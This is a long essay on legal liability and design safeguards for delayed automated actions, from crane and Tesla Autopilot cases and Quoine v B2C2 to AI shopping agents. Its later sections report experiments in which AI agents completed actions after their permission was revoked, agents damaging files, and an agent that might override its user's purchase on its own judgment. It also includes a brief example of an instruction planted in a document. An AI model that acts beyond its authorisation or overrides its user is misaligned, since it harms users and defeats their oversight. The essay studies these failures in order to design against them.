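When a machine controls the timing of a human's action, dividing the damages works better than a rule that concentrates on the final seconds before an accident. Such a rule makes earlier mistakes easy to miss, and the most important mistake may be a fifteen-second expiry that somebody chose months before.

### Gates that fail, and products sold without one

A person injured by a product can sue its manufacturer. American courts distinguish a product that left the factory faulty from one whose design or warnings are inadequate. If a crane's swing sensor was wired wrongly and the controller lowered a swinging load onto a worker, he would usually have to prove only that the fault existed and injured him, not that anyone was careless.

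In the accident, however, the crane worked as its makers intended. The worker would have to argue that the design was defective, and many courts would ask whether a reasonable alternative would have been worth its cost. Suppose a sensor for people under the load costs £2,000 over the life of the crane, and its false alarms waste another £1,000 of working time. If it prevents a £1 million injury on one crane in 200, it saves £5,000 per crane on average, so leaving it out looks like a defect. If the false alarms cost £4,000 instead, the sensor costs more than it saves, and leaving it out no longer looks like a defect. A manufacturer's liability for a wrongful release can therefore depend on how often the sensor would wrongly refuse to release a load.

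Manufacturers have long faced claims that a machine should have had a gate. In *Bexiga v Havir Manufacturing* (1972), a young worker crushed his hand in a punch press that he operated with a foot pedal. An expert testified that the press could have had two buttons, which would have kept both hands out of the way before it moved. The manufacturer had expected the buyer to add any safety devices, but the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a jury could find the manufacturer liable. The court also held that the manufacturer could not blame the worker for carelessness that such a device is meant to guard against.

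Claims over missing automatic brakes are a more recent version of this argument, although these brakes are not gates, because they start the action themselves. In *Varela v FCA US* (2022), a Jeep without automatic braking had hit a car and killed a four-year-old girl. The manufacturer argued that federal regulators had chosen to encourage the technology without requiring it, and that this choice overrode state law. The Arizona Supreme Court disagreed and let the claim go ahead, without deciding whether the Jeep was defective. In *Butler v Daimler Trucks* (2023), which followed a fatal lorry crash in Kansas, the claimants lost in a federal appeals court because they lacked admissible expert evidence. A claim over a missing safety system can get to court, but the claimant has to prove that the particular vehicle needed it.

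Wrongful refusals are the hardest to sue over, as Mracek found after the surgical robot stopped. If a refusal costs only money, such as a day's wages for bricklayers waiting under an idle crane, American product liability law generally leaves the contract between buyer and seller to decide who bears the loss. Under *Riegel v Medtronic* (2008), the most thorough kind of federal approval protects a medical device's manufacturer from most claims that the device should have been designed differently.

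A 2024 European Union directive may make these cases easier to prove. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. If a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court can presume the product was defective. That could help someone who needs a gate's logs to find out why it blocked an action.

### Benavides v Tesla

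*Benavides v Tesla* concerned a car that gave its driver too much freedom. On 25 April 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee dropped his phone and bent to look for it while his Tesla Model S was in Autopilot. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026). It hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, where Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the vehicle. Benavides Leon was killed and Angulo was severely injured.

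McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and Tesla argued that the driver alone had caused the crash. The claimants answered that Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways but let drivers switch it on elsewhere. In effect, they complained that the car lacked a gate that would have prevented Autopilot from starting on that road.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jurors awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The compensation figures are Tesla's share of about $129 million in total. Under a rule that the driver is always responsible for what his car does, Tesla would have owed nothing.

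Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to throw out the verdict. She refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed, and the case was still pending in August 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) describes a brief that business groups filed in July, objecting to any duty to fit features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the appeals court to reverse the judgment, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That would be about $128 million, based on Tesla's share of the compensation.

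The business groups are right that a jury that knows about one terrible crash may underrate how much a restriction would annoy thousands of careful drivers. But if industry standards settled the matter, manufacturers could avoid liability by all leaving out the same safeguard. The verdict does not bind other courts, but even if it is overturned on appeal, it shows that jurors can blame a driver heavily and still make the manufacturer pay for not stopping him.

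### Quoine v B2C2: trades at 250 times the market price

Contract law must deal with automated systems that do exactly what they were programmed to do but produce a result that nobody wanted. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and did about 98 per cent of the market-making on it, which meant constantly offering to buy and sell so that other traders could find someone to deal with. Its market-making program copied prices from other exchanges.

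On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that placed orders for bitcoin and ether, another cryptocurrency, so the program stopped placing them. Nobody got a warning, because someone had switched off the error messages. By 19 April other traders had used up so many of the existing orders that the platform miscalculated the position of two customers who had borrowed ether. The miscalculation showed that they might not be able to repay, so the platform automatically placed orders for them to buy ether at the best available price.

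The best available price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software normally based its offers on other orders on the platform. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether in case there were too few orders to work from. In 13 trades around midnight, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the going rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, it would have received about 12. One of the two customers had only 13.5 bitcoin, but the platform sold some 3,000 on that customer's behalf.

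Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on a term in Quoine's conditions that made completed orders irreversible. Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. If one party to a contract is mistaken about a basic term, such as the price, and the other actually knows this, the contract is void. In Singapore, a court can also set a contract aside if the other party ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

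Both sides' software had made the trades without the people concerned knowing, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted. Four of the five held that the programmer's did. B2C2's program always gave the same output for the same input, so what it did reflected what its programmer, Boonen, had decided. The trial judge had considered only what Boonen knew when writing the code. The majority also considered what he knew up to the time of the contract, since someone might learn of a mistake after the code was written and leave the program running to profit from it.

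They then asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the fallback price, and had meant to take advantage of that. The trial judge had found that the price was mainly there to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions. Boonen had also reduced it from a very high figure to 50 and then to 10, and did not know about the fault at Quoine until after the trades.

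The majority also thought that the customers had not been mistaken about the price. Their software had bought at the best available price, as it was meant to. They had wrongly assumed that the platform would work properly, and B2C2 was not responsible for that. The majority also rejected Quoine's proposal to imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor just before the deal. The parties had chosen a system that gave them no last look at the terms, and the judges refused to add one afterwards. B2C2 won its contract claim, but the judges rejected the trial judge's finding that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust for it.

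### The dissent and the critics

Mance, the fifth judge, would have let Quoine undo the trades. At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen had emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". To Mance, this proved that any reasonable trader would have recognised the error at once, and the result should not change because the trades happened while everyone was asleep. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," Mance wrote. Under Mance's test, the court considers what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought, and may refuse relief if third parties would suffer.

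Critics of the trial judgment had already objected to its treatment of time. Nik Yeo and Joseph Farmer pointed out that the last human input must come before the trades, so a programmer could hardly know of a mistake that had not yet happened. Low and Mik thought it unrealistic to expect a programmer to foresee a mistake. They also warned that requiring knowledge at the time of the trade would make anyone who traded by algorithm immune from the doctrine. The majority replied that the programmer need only foresee the type of mistake, not its details.

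That reply does not fully answer the critics. A programmer can nearly always think of an honest reason why someone might accept a strange price, so the condition that *only* a mistaken party would accept it is very hard to meet. Mance's test avoids this problem and matches what Boonen thought when he woke. But it would make automated trades less certain. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Nobody argued that those sales were an obstacle to reversing the trades, but a court would often find such chains of sales difficult to unwind.

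The software in *Quoine* was only partly like a gate, because nobody commanded the particular trades. The majority's rule about time still works well for a gated action. Under that rule, what a person knew from t0 to t1 counts, so a trader who gives an order in good faith but learns of the other side's mistake during the hold cannot safely leave the order in place. The rule may not suit a system that learns, because its programmer's intentions explain less of what it does. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for computers that could be said to have minds of their own.

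### The UN's model law

The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, has since drafted rules that cover both kinds of system. It adopted them as the Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 (UN Information Service, 2024), and the General Assembly passed a resolution on the model law without a vote that December. The model law is a template for national legislation and binds nobody until a state enacts it.

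Under article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed what the system did. Article 7 attributes the system's action to a person using the procedure the parties agreed on. If they did not agree on one, the action is attributed to whoever "uses the system for that purpose", even if the result was unexpected. This wording is clear when a company's software buys supplies for it, but less clear when a broker's gate holds and then releases a share order, because the customer and the broker both use the gate, for different purposes.

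Article 8 is optional and covers surprises like the one in *Quoine*. A party cannot rely on an automated action if the other party could not reasonably have expected it and the first party knew or should have known that the other did not expect it. Quoine would have had a better argument under this article because it does not require that *only* a mistaken party could have accepted the price. But article 8 sets no time for judging the first party's knowledge, so the majority and Mance could each have read it in their own way.

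Companies can fill such gaps with contract terms. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides standard terms for this purpose, but in May 2026 it was still a working draft that the European Law Institute had not approved.

### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, which became law in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, addresses liability for harm involving AI. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Amendments in September 2025 clarified the law's effect on other defences, according to a legislative analysis (California Legislature, 2025). The law firm Baker Botts calls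 the ban narrow but targeted.

If the crane accident happened in California, the manufacturer could not avoid liability by arguing that the controller lowered the bricks by itself, but it could still argue that the operator should have kept watching. The law might not apply, because it defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and a controller that compares a swing with a two-degree limit may be too simple to qualify as AI.

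| Question about a delayed action | UNCITRAL Model Law | AB 316 |
|---|---|---|
| Is a contract valid if nobody looked at it when it took effect? | Yes, as far as human review is concerned | Does not cover this |
| Whose act is the release? | That of the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties agree otherwise | Does not settle this, but nobody can blame the AI's autonomy |
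| When must a person have known of a problem? | Not specified | Not specified |
| Does a change of mind before the release count? | Left to other law | Left to other law |
| How do several people share the loss? | Left to other law | According to the usual rules on causation and fault |

Under contract law in England and Singapore, a person can generally withdraw an offer until someone accepts it, so a trader whose order is waiting for a match can still cancel if the cancellation gets through in time. If the platform provides no way to cancel, her position depends on the terms she agreed to when she opened the account.

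## What this implies for the design of AI agents

A trader chooses the price at which an order should go through, but someone who tells an AI agent to "buy when the price drops" leaves the agent to decide how large a drop counts, which shops to watch and how long to keep looking. The agent therefore sets part of the release condition as well as checking whether it has been met, whereas a crane's controller only checks.

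An assistant, or the platform it runs on, can also hold or refuse a command the user wants carried out now. Suppose an employee tells an assistant at 4 pm to submit a bid that is due at 5. Her company's platform holds any outgoing file that seems to contain personal data and sends the alert to an inbox nobody reads until morning, so the bid misses its deadline. Somebody else wrote this release condition, and she didn't know it existed. She gave the right command and got no sign that it was being held, like a clinician whose defibrillator silently waits for an R wave.

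### A coffee machine nobody needed

On 1 October a café owner whose coffee machine is failing tells a shopping agent to buy a certain £1,200 model "when the price drops". By default, the agent counts only a fall of at least 15 per cent as a drop and keeps an instruction in force for 90 days. On 20 October a friend who is closing a restaurant sells her a good machine. They arrange the sale by email, in an account the agent can read. On 28 November a retailer cuts the price of the model to £960 in a clearance sale that allows no returns. The agent pays at 3:12 am, and the owner finds the receipt when she wakes up.

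| Party | What it chose | What it knew or could have found out |
|---|---|---|
| Café owner | To give the instruction, and later not to cancel it | She had another machine, but had forgotten the instruction and never seen the 90-day setting |
| Developer of the agent | The 15 per cent, the 90 days, and no message before a purchase | Many users' needs change within 90 days |
| Agent | The offer and the moment | The price and the ban on returns, and the email if it had looked |
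| Retailer | The price and the ban on returns | Nothing about why anyone wanted the machine |
| Payment service | To approve the charge | The card was valid and the price was under the owner's £1,000 limit |

The result was bad even though every test passed. The owner gave the command, so the purchase would probably count as hers under UNCITRAL's model law. But by t1, 58 days after t0, she no longer intended to buy a machine.

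If she never saw the 90-day setting, the developer should probably bear most of the loss, because anyone who read the defaults could have predicted this kind of purchase, though not this particular one. If she had chosen 90 days herself and ignored a reminder, she should bear most of the loss.

The shopping agent's developer also has a weaker excuse than the crane's manufacturer. The agent could have found evidence in its user's inbox that her reason no longer applied, whereas a car can recheck the reason only for manoeuvres it proposed itself.

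### How permissions go stale

Agents can act on a permission after the facts behind it have changed. This can happen when they queue an action, pass part of a job to another agent, or keep a login token after the conversation ends. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a queued message whose recipient's contact details change before the message is sent. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a case from the security organisation OWASP in which a purchasing agent obtains authorisation, the user's spending limit then falls, and the agent goes ahead on the old authorisation.

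This can happen without an attack. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) reports two faults in a business AI platform in daily use, both caused by ordinary engineering decisions. When the software failed to tie a user's session to one workspace, it silently gave the session wider access. Another component reported success even though the tie had failed.

An agent can also exceed an approval that isn't stale. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for faults that have since been fixed. In five, the product kept relying on an approval after something had changed. For example, a user approved a script and the product later ran a rewritten version. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval had never covered. Thirteen of the 17 advisories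 concern a single product, so the collection can't show how common such faults are.

### When to check permission

Tallam compares three times at which a system can check whether an agent still has permission. In the café case, the agent would have passed all three, because the owner never withdrew any permission. Suppose instead that she had cut the agent's spending limit to £500 on 10 November.

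| When the system checks | Main weakness | What happens to the £960 purchase |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the task | Misses every later change | It goes through |
| At each access | May stop a task halfway and leave work to undo | The payment fails |
| At completion | Wastes work that nobody may use | The check fails, but the money has gone |

Checking permissions when a task finishes suits a research report, because the system can still withhold the report from someone who has lost access to its sources, but it doesn't suit tasks that have effects before they finish. Tallam treats the choice of when to check as a matter of governance, but considers checking at each access the sounder default for fast agents.

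Even when permission is checked at each access, an unauthorised action can get through if the permission changes between the check and the action. Santos-Grueiro compared ways of handling this on three small systems, testing each method with twelve authorised and twelve unauthorised actions. With no check, all twelve unauthorised actions went through. Rechecking the affected record just before the action stopped only three. When the service checked everything and made the change in one indivisible step, it stopped all twelve. Every method let the authorised actions through.

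### Time limits and caps

Many systems deal with stale permissions by giving tokens a short life. If someone revokes an agent's permission and the services it uses don't learn of this, the token keeps working until it expires. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, shows that the possible damage then grows with the agent's speed:

unauthorised actions ≤ actions per second × token lifetime in seconds

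An agent that makes ten requests a second with a 60-second token can make 600 after its user has revoked permission. A person clicking once a second could make 60. If the token instead allows a fixed number of actions, n, the speed drops out:

unauthorised actions ≤ n

With a cap of five, the agent can make at most five unauthorised requests, because it then has to apply for a new token and the issuer refuses. If it had already made two requests when the revocation came, it can make only three more.

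In Parakhin's main simulation, an agent made 100 requests per time step. It could make 6,000 unauthorised requests with a token that lasted 60 steps, but only 50 with a token capped at 50 requests. The simulation had no random element, so it confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test a real system. In another simulation, with ten slower agents, the cap did no better than the time limit, allowing an average of 32.3 unauthorised actions compared with 29.9.

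A cap also slows the agent, because it has to renew its token more often. Parakhin puts the overhead at 2 per cent of operations for a cap of 50 and 10 per cent for a cap of ten. The same formula gives 20 per cent for a cap of five. The cap also counts every action equally, regardless of harm, even though a single request can delete a database.

A cap alone is a poor safeguard against a slow agent. The café owner's agent bought one machine in 58 days, so a cap of five would have let it buy four more at any later date. A token with both a cap and a time limit stops the agent at whichever it reaches first, which protects against both fast agents and old instructions.

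### Approving one exact action

Several proposals from 2026 limit each approval to a single action. In Santos-Grueiro's version, the approval specifies the target, the operation, the exact content and the facts the approval depends on. The service that makes the change checks all of these in the same step as the change.

Software must check that the same approval is both live and for the current price. Suppose the café owner approves the machine at £960. The price rises to £990, and she approves that too, but then withdraws the second approval and leaves the first in place. Software that checked the two conditions separately would find a live approval in the first and a matching price in the second, although no live approval covers £990.

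Shajari's system gives each state of an agent's authority a version number, which goes up whenever the authority changes. In one example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under version 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence about market conditions then leads the system to cut the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42. When the queued order reaches the final check, the system rejects it, and the agent has to apply again. This works only if information about the change reaches the system, and no version number would have gone up when the café owner bought her friend's machine.

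In Santos-Grueiro's tests, these checks took less than a millisecond on average, out of about 50 for the whole operation. Wrongful refusals are a bigger problem. When sixteen workers tried to change the same record at once, one succeeded and the other fifteen had to start again, because the first change made their approvals out of date. All five AI models tested also sent two approved changes to a record together, and the strict check refused the second for the same reason.

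*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) measured a larger loss. The system blocked all 44 attacks the researchers submitted and let through 44 matching legitimate proposals. But its strictest setting, which required an exact match with what the user had approved, cut the agents' success at legitimate tasks by 35 to 44 percentage points. In a separate comparison, agents completed nine or ten more legitimate tasks under a looser setting than under an exact one, with no unsafe effects in 864 runs. A user who approves "a return ticket to Leeds on Friday, under £80" has probably given enough detail without naming the train.

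An approval can specify an action exactly and still be a poor one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. Sending a file to a colleague looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the previous step added salary data to it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that when an agent split one payment into many small ones, a limit on the total gave protection but a limit on each payment gave none.

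### Whether agents notice that a permission has gone

Santos-Grueiro tested whether AI agents check for themselves that they are still authorised to act. The study gave five AI models tasks such as updating records and told them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the approval or one of its conditions changed. In some runs the agent received no signal of this, in some it received a notice, and in some it had a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent finished the task without authorisation.

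| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

(The totals for Claude Fable 5 leave out runs in which its provider's safety filter declined to answer.)

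The three stronger models almost always respected a notice, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly used the status tool. Without a signal, the agents often went ahead even when their ordinary tools would have revealed the change. Newer models may look more often, but a permission can disappear after an agent last looks, so the service still has to check.

Common measures of success can hide actions taken without permission. In a standard benchmark, Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission just before an agent changed a customer's order or address, and the official scoring still gave the unauthorised changes full marks.

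Refusing an agent at the last step does not have to waste its work. In a set of programming tasks, someone revoked the permission to publish without notice, and the service then refused to publish the finished code. In eleven of twelve runs, the three stronger models published it to a separate test site instead, which their instructions allowed. In the other run, the model stopped.

### Stopping the agents that an agent has hired

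An agent can delegate, so a user who presses cancel may stop only the first of several agents. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a shutdown that seems complete because the system acknowledges the cancellation, the token stops working and the original program exits. But the program had already put a message in another company's queue and reserved something there, and a remote worker can still turn that reservation into a completed action.

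One proposal is to give the user's original permission a number, which goes up when she revokes it. Every service that could still act must then refuse requests that carry the old number and account for the work it had already accepted. The system reports that everything has stopped only if all the services confirm this. Otherwise it reports that something is still running, or that it can't tell. A worker with separate permission from somebody else can carry on under that permission.

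In the tests, a late action still went through in two runs that relied on cancellation alone and in one that raised the number but installed no barrier. Barriers stopped the late action in all four runs that had them. The tests used no outside services, and the scheme can't include a provider that offers no way to query or block its pending work.

Delegation can also turn permission for one action into permission for several. Zhou and Zhang imagine a user who authorises the purchase of one item. Her agent asks two other agents to look for it and allows each to buy one, so she may end up with two. The agents can prevent this by sharing a count of permitted purchases and reserving the single purchase from it before paying. Retries can also cause duplicate purchases, because the shop may already have taken the money when a payment request times out. Ordinary software can resend the request with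 the same reference number so that the shop recognises the duplicate, but an AI agent may respond to the timeout by changing the order or trying another shop.

Tong and colleagues handle this by keeping the reservation until the payment provider confirms what happened. Their system allows a replacement only after the provider confirms that the first payment failed and can't go through later. In 30 trials using the test mode of Stripe, a payment company, they sent a confirmation and a cancellation at the same time. The cancellation took effect every time, and Stripe charged nothing. Other providers may not report outcomes as clearly.

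### Approval fatigue

Asking the user before anything important happens is only a partial safeguard, because people approve many things they shouldn't. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who had to approve an agent's actions allowed 96 of the 238 requests that went beyond its task, or 40 per cent. Among the first 94 participants, rules that people wrote themselves in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the approval prompts did.

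*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. The user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched to automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or deadlines instead of growing trust. An agent could therefore be wrong to infer from repeated approval that its user wants fewer checks.

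According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), an agent whose reviewers approve everything has more autonomy in practice than its settings suggest. A firm should record how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It can also insert wrong proposals, which the system blocks before they take effect, to test whether reviewers notice. Citigroup had no such checks on its dismissed warnings.

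Asking for approval less often helps only if the agent still asks about the right actions. *Approve What, Exactly?* modelled this, assuming that each prompt makes the user more likely to approve the next one. In the model, asking only about amounts and new payees left substantial risk, mostly from actions the agent no longer asked about.

### Signed purchase mandates

Payment companies have begun to record the user's permission in a signed document. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, first published in September 2025, a shopper who is there to approve a purchase signs a "cart mandate" for particular goods at a particular price, while one who will be away signs an "intent mandate" beforehand. In the first version, the intent mandate contains a description in ordinary language and an expiry, and it can restrict the purchase to certain shops or products, or to returnable goods. A third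 mandate signals to the card network and the bank that an agent was involved.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe published the same month, takes a narrower approach. The agent gives the shop a payment token that works only for that shop, up to a maximum amount, until a set time.

An intent mandate would have helped the café owner if it had required returnable goods or expired after 30 days. It would also have settled any dispute about what she had authorised. But her signature on 1 October doesn't prove what she wanted on 28 November. She could have put her reason in the description, but a payment provider has no practical way of checking whether an old coffee machine is still failing, and only the agent is in a position to do so.

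A mandate could even leave her worse off. If she has signed a permission to buy a machine for under £1,000, the retailer and the bank have a strong case that she authorised the purchase. Her signature should carry that weight only if she saw the terms that mattered, much as the weight of an advance directive depends on how the patient came to agree to it.

### Obey, ask again or stop

Suppose the agent does read the email about the friend's machine before it pays. It could buy anyway, ask the owner, or drop the order. Asking has a cost, because the offer may end before she answers. Let p be the chance that she no longer wants the machine, L her loss if the agent buys it anyway, q the chance that the offer ends first, and S the saving she would then miss. Ignoring the nuisance of the message, asking is better when

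p × L > (1 − p) × q × S

Suppose she could resell an unwanted machine for £560, so that L is £400, and suppose the saving is £240 and q is 10 per cent. Two days after the instruction, p, the chance that she has changed her mind, might be 1 per cent. The expected loss is then £4 from buying at once and about £24 from asking first, so the agent should buy. After 58 days p might be 20 per cent. The expected loss is then £80 from buying and about £19 from asking, so the agent should ask. If she could return the machine for £10 postage, the agent should buy unless p was above about 70 per cent. Nobody can know p this precisely, but an agent can take account of the time that has passed and of evidence such as the email.

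If she doesn't answer, the agent needs a default. It should usually stop if it is buying goods she can't return. But if she has told it to renew the café's insurance before the policy lapses, stopping is riskier, and the agent should normally renew without her answer.

OpenAI addresses the general question in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The version of 29 October 2026 treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models also need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding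 of what people want. On this reading, the owner's instruction of 1 October is a clear signal of what she wanted then, but her email is better evidence of what she wants now.

That doesn't justify an agent's refusal to buy a coffee machine because it thinks £960 is too much. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* asks models to follow the applicable instructions even when some people would disagree with the result. If models chose which instructions to follow according to the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be deciding moral questions for a very large number of people. An agent that asks its user whether she still wants something, rather than overruling her, is deferring to her judgment.

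Zhou and Zhang take a stricter position than OpenAI, though not in reply to it. They hold that context can help an agent choose within the permission it has but can't widen that permission, which only someone entitled to change it can do. For example, the agent may use a trusted directory to work out which Alice the user meant, but an instruction in a document to copy in Bob doesn't authorise the agent to do so.

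The difference would matter if the £960 machine sold out and the retailer offered a better one for £980. An agent reasoning from what the owner values might buy it, since she wanted a good machine at a low price. On Zhou and Zhang's view, the agent has to ask her first, because she authorised only one model. This seems right when the agent is spending money, because evidence good enough to justify a pause may be much too weak to justify a different purchase. A forged email should at worst make her miss a discount. The agent will ask more questions under this approach, but Zhou and Zhang suggest reducing them by agreeing some flexibility in advance, such as any machine from the same maker under £1,000. Some questions will remain, because people can't foresee every condition on their own intentions.

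Training a model to make these judgments is harder than stating them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. A two-month-old order contradicted by one email is a difficult case.

### Five design rules

**Every command should expire.** The limit should cover time and number of uses, and the user should see it when she gives the command. But people give standing instructions so that they can forget about them, and if an order lapses the day before the sale the user was waiting for, that is a wrongful refusal. A developer can reduce this risk with a reminder and a one-tap renewal shortly before the command expires. The default time limit should depend on how quickly the reasons for such a command usually change, perhaps minutes for a share order and a month for a coffee machine.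 Someone waiting for a discount on a rare book might reasonably choose a year.

**An agent should recheck the reason for an instruction as well as the permission.** This would have caught the café owner's purchase, which passed every permission check. It could also lead the agent to search her private life for signs that she has changed her mind. She should therefore be able to choose whether to say at the start why she wants something and where the agent may look. If she says nothing, the agent can still ask her when the instruction is old and the purchase is hard to reverse. The agent will sometimes misjudge her reasons, so when a reason no longer seems to hold, it should ask her rather than silently refuse.

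**Platforms should tell users about holds and refusals.** The employee whose bid missed its deadline needed one message at 4:01 pm, with the reason for the hold and the name of someone who could release it. Frequent messages tire users, so a platform should send one only when the outcome will differ from what the user expects. If an agent is still waiting for a lower price, a line on a status page is enough. A security team that wants to keep its tests secret can tell the user that a file is waiting without explaining what triggered the hold. The agent should get the notice too, since the stronger models in Santos-Grueiro's experiment nearly always acted on such notices.

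**A cancel button should stop queued actions and delegated agents**, though no developer can guarantee this for services run by other companies. A button that displays "cancelled" when the system has only sent a request is worse than no button, because the user stops watching. Zhu and Wang's three answers are more accurate: everything has stopped, something is still running, or the system can't determine which. The user also needs time to press the button. A ten-minute pause before the payment at 3:12 am would not have helped someone who was asleep, so for a purchase she can't return, the agent should wait until morning if the offer will still be open.

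**The system should record who set the release condition.** *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) argues that people should be able to trace each consequential action to a human, see that it stayed within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. If the record contains only the user's click on "accept", it could easily help the company more than it helps her. It should also show which settings were defaults, who could change them, and whether she ever saw them. She should be able to get a copy without suing. In the café owner's case, a useful entry would read "expiry 90 days, set by the developer, not shown to the user".
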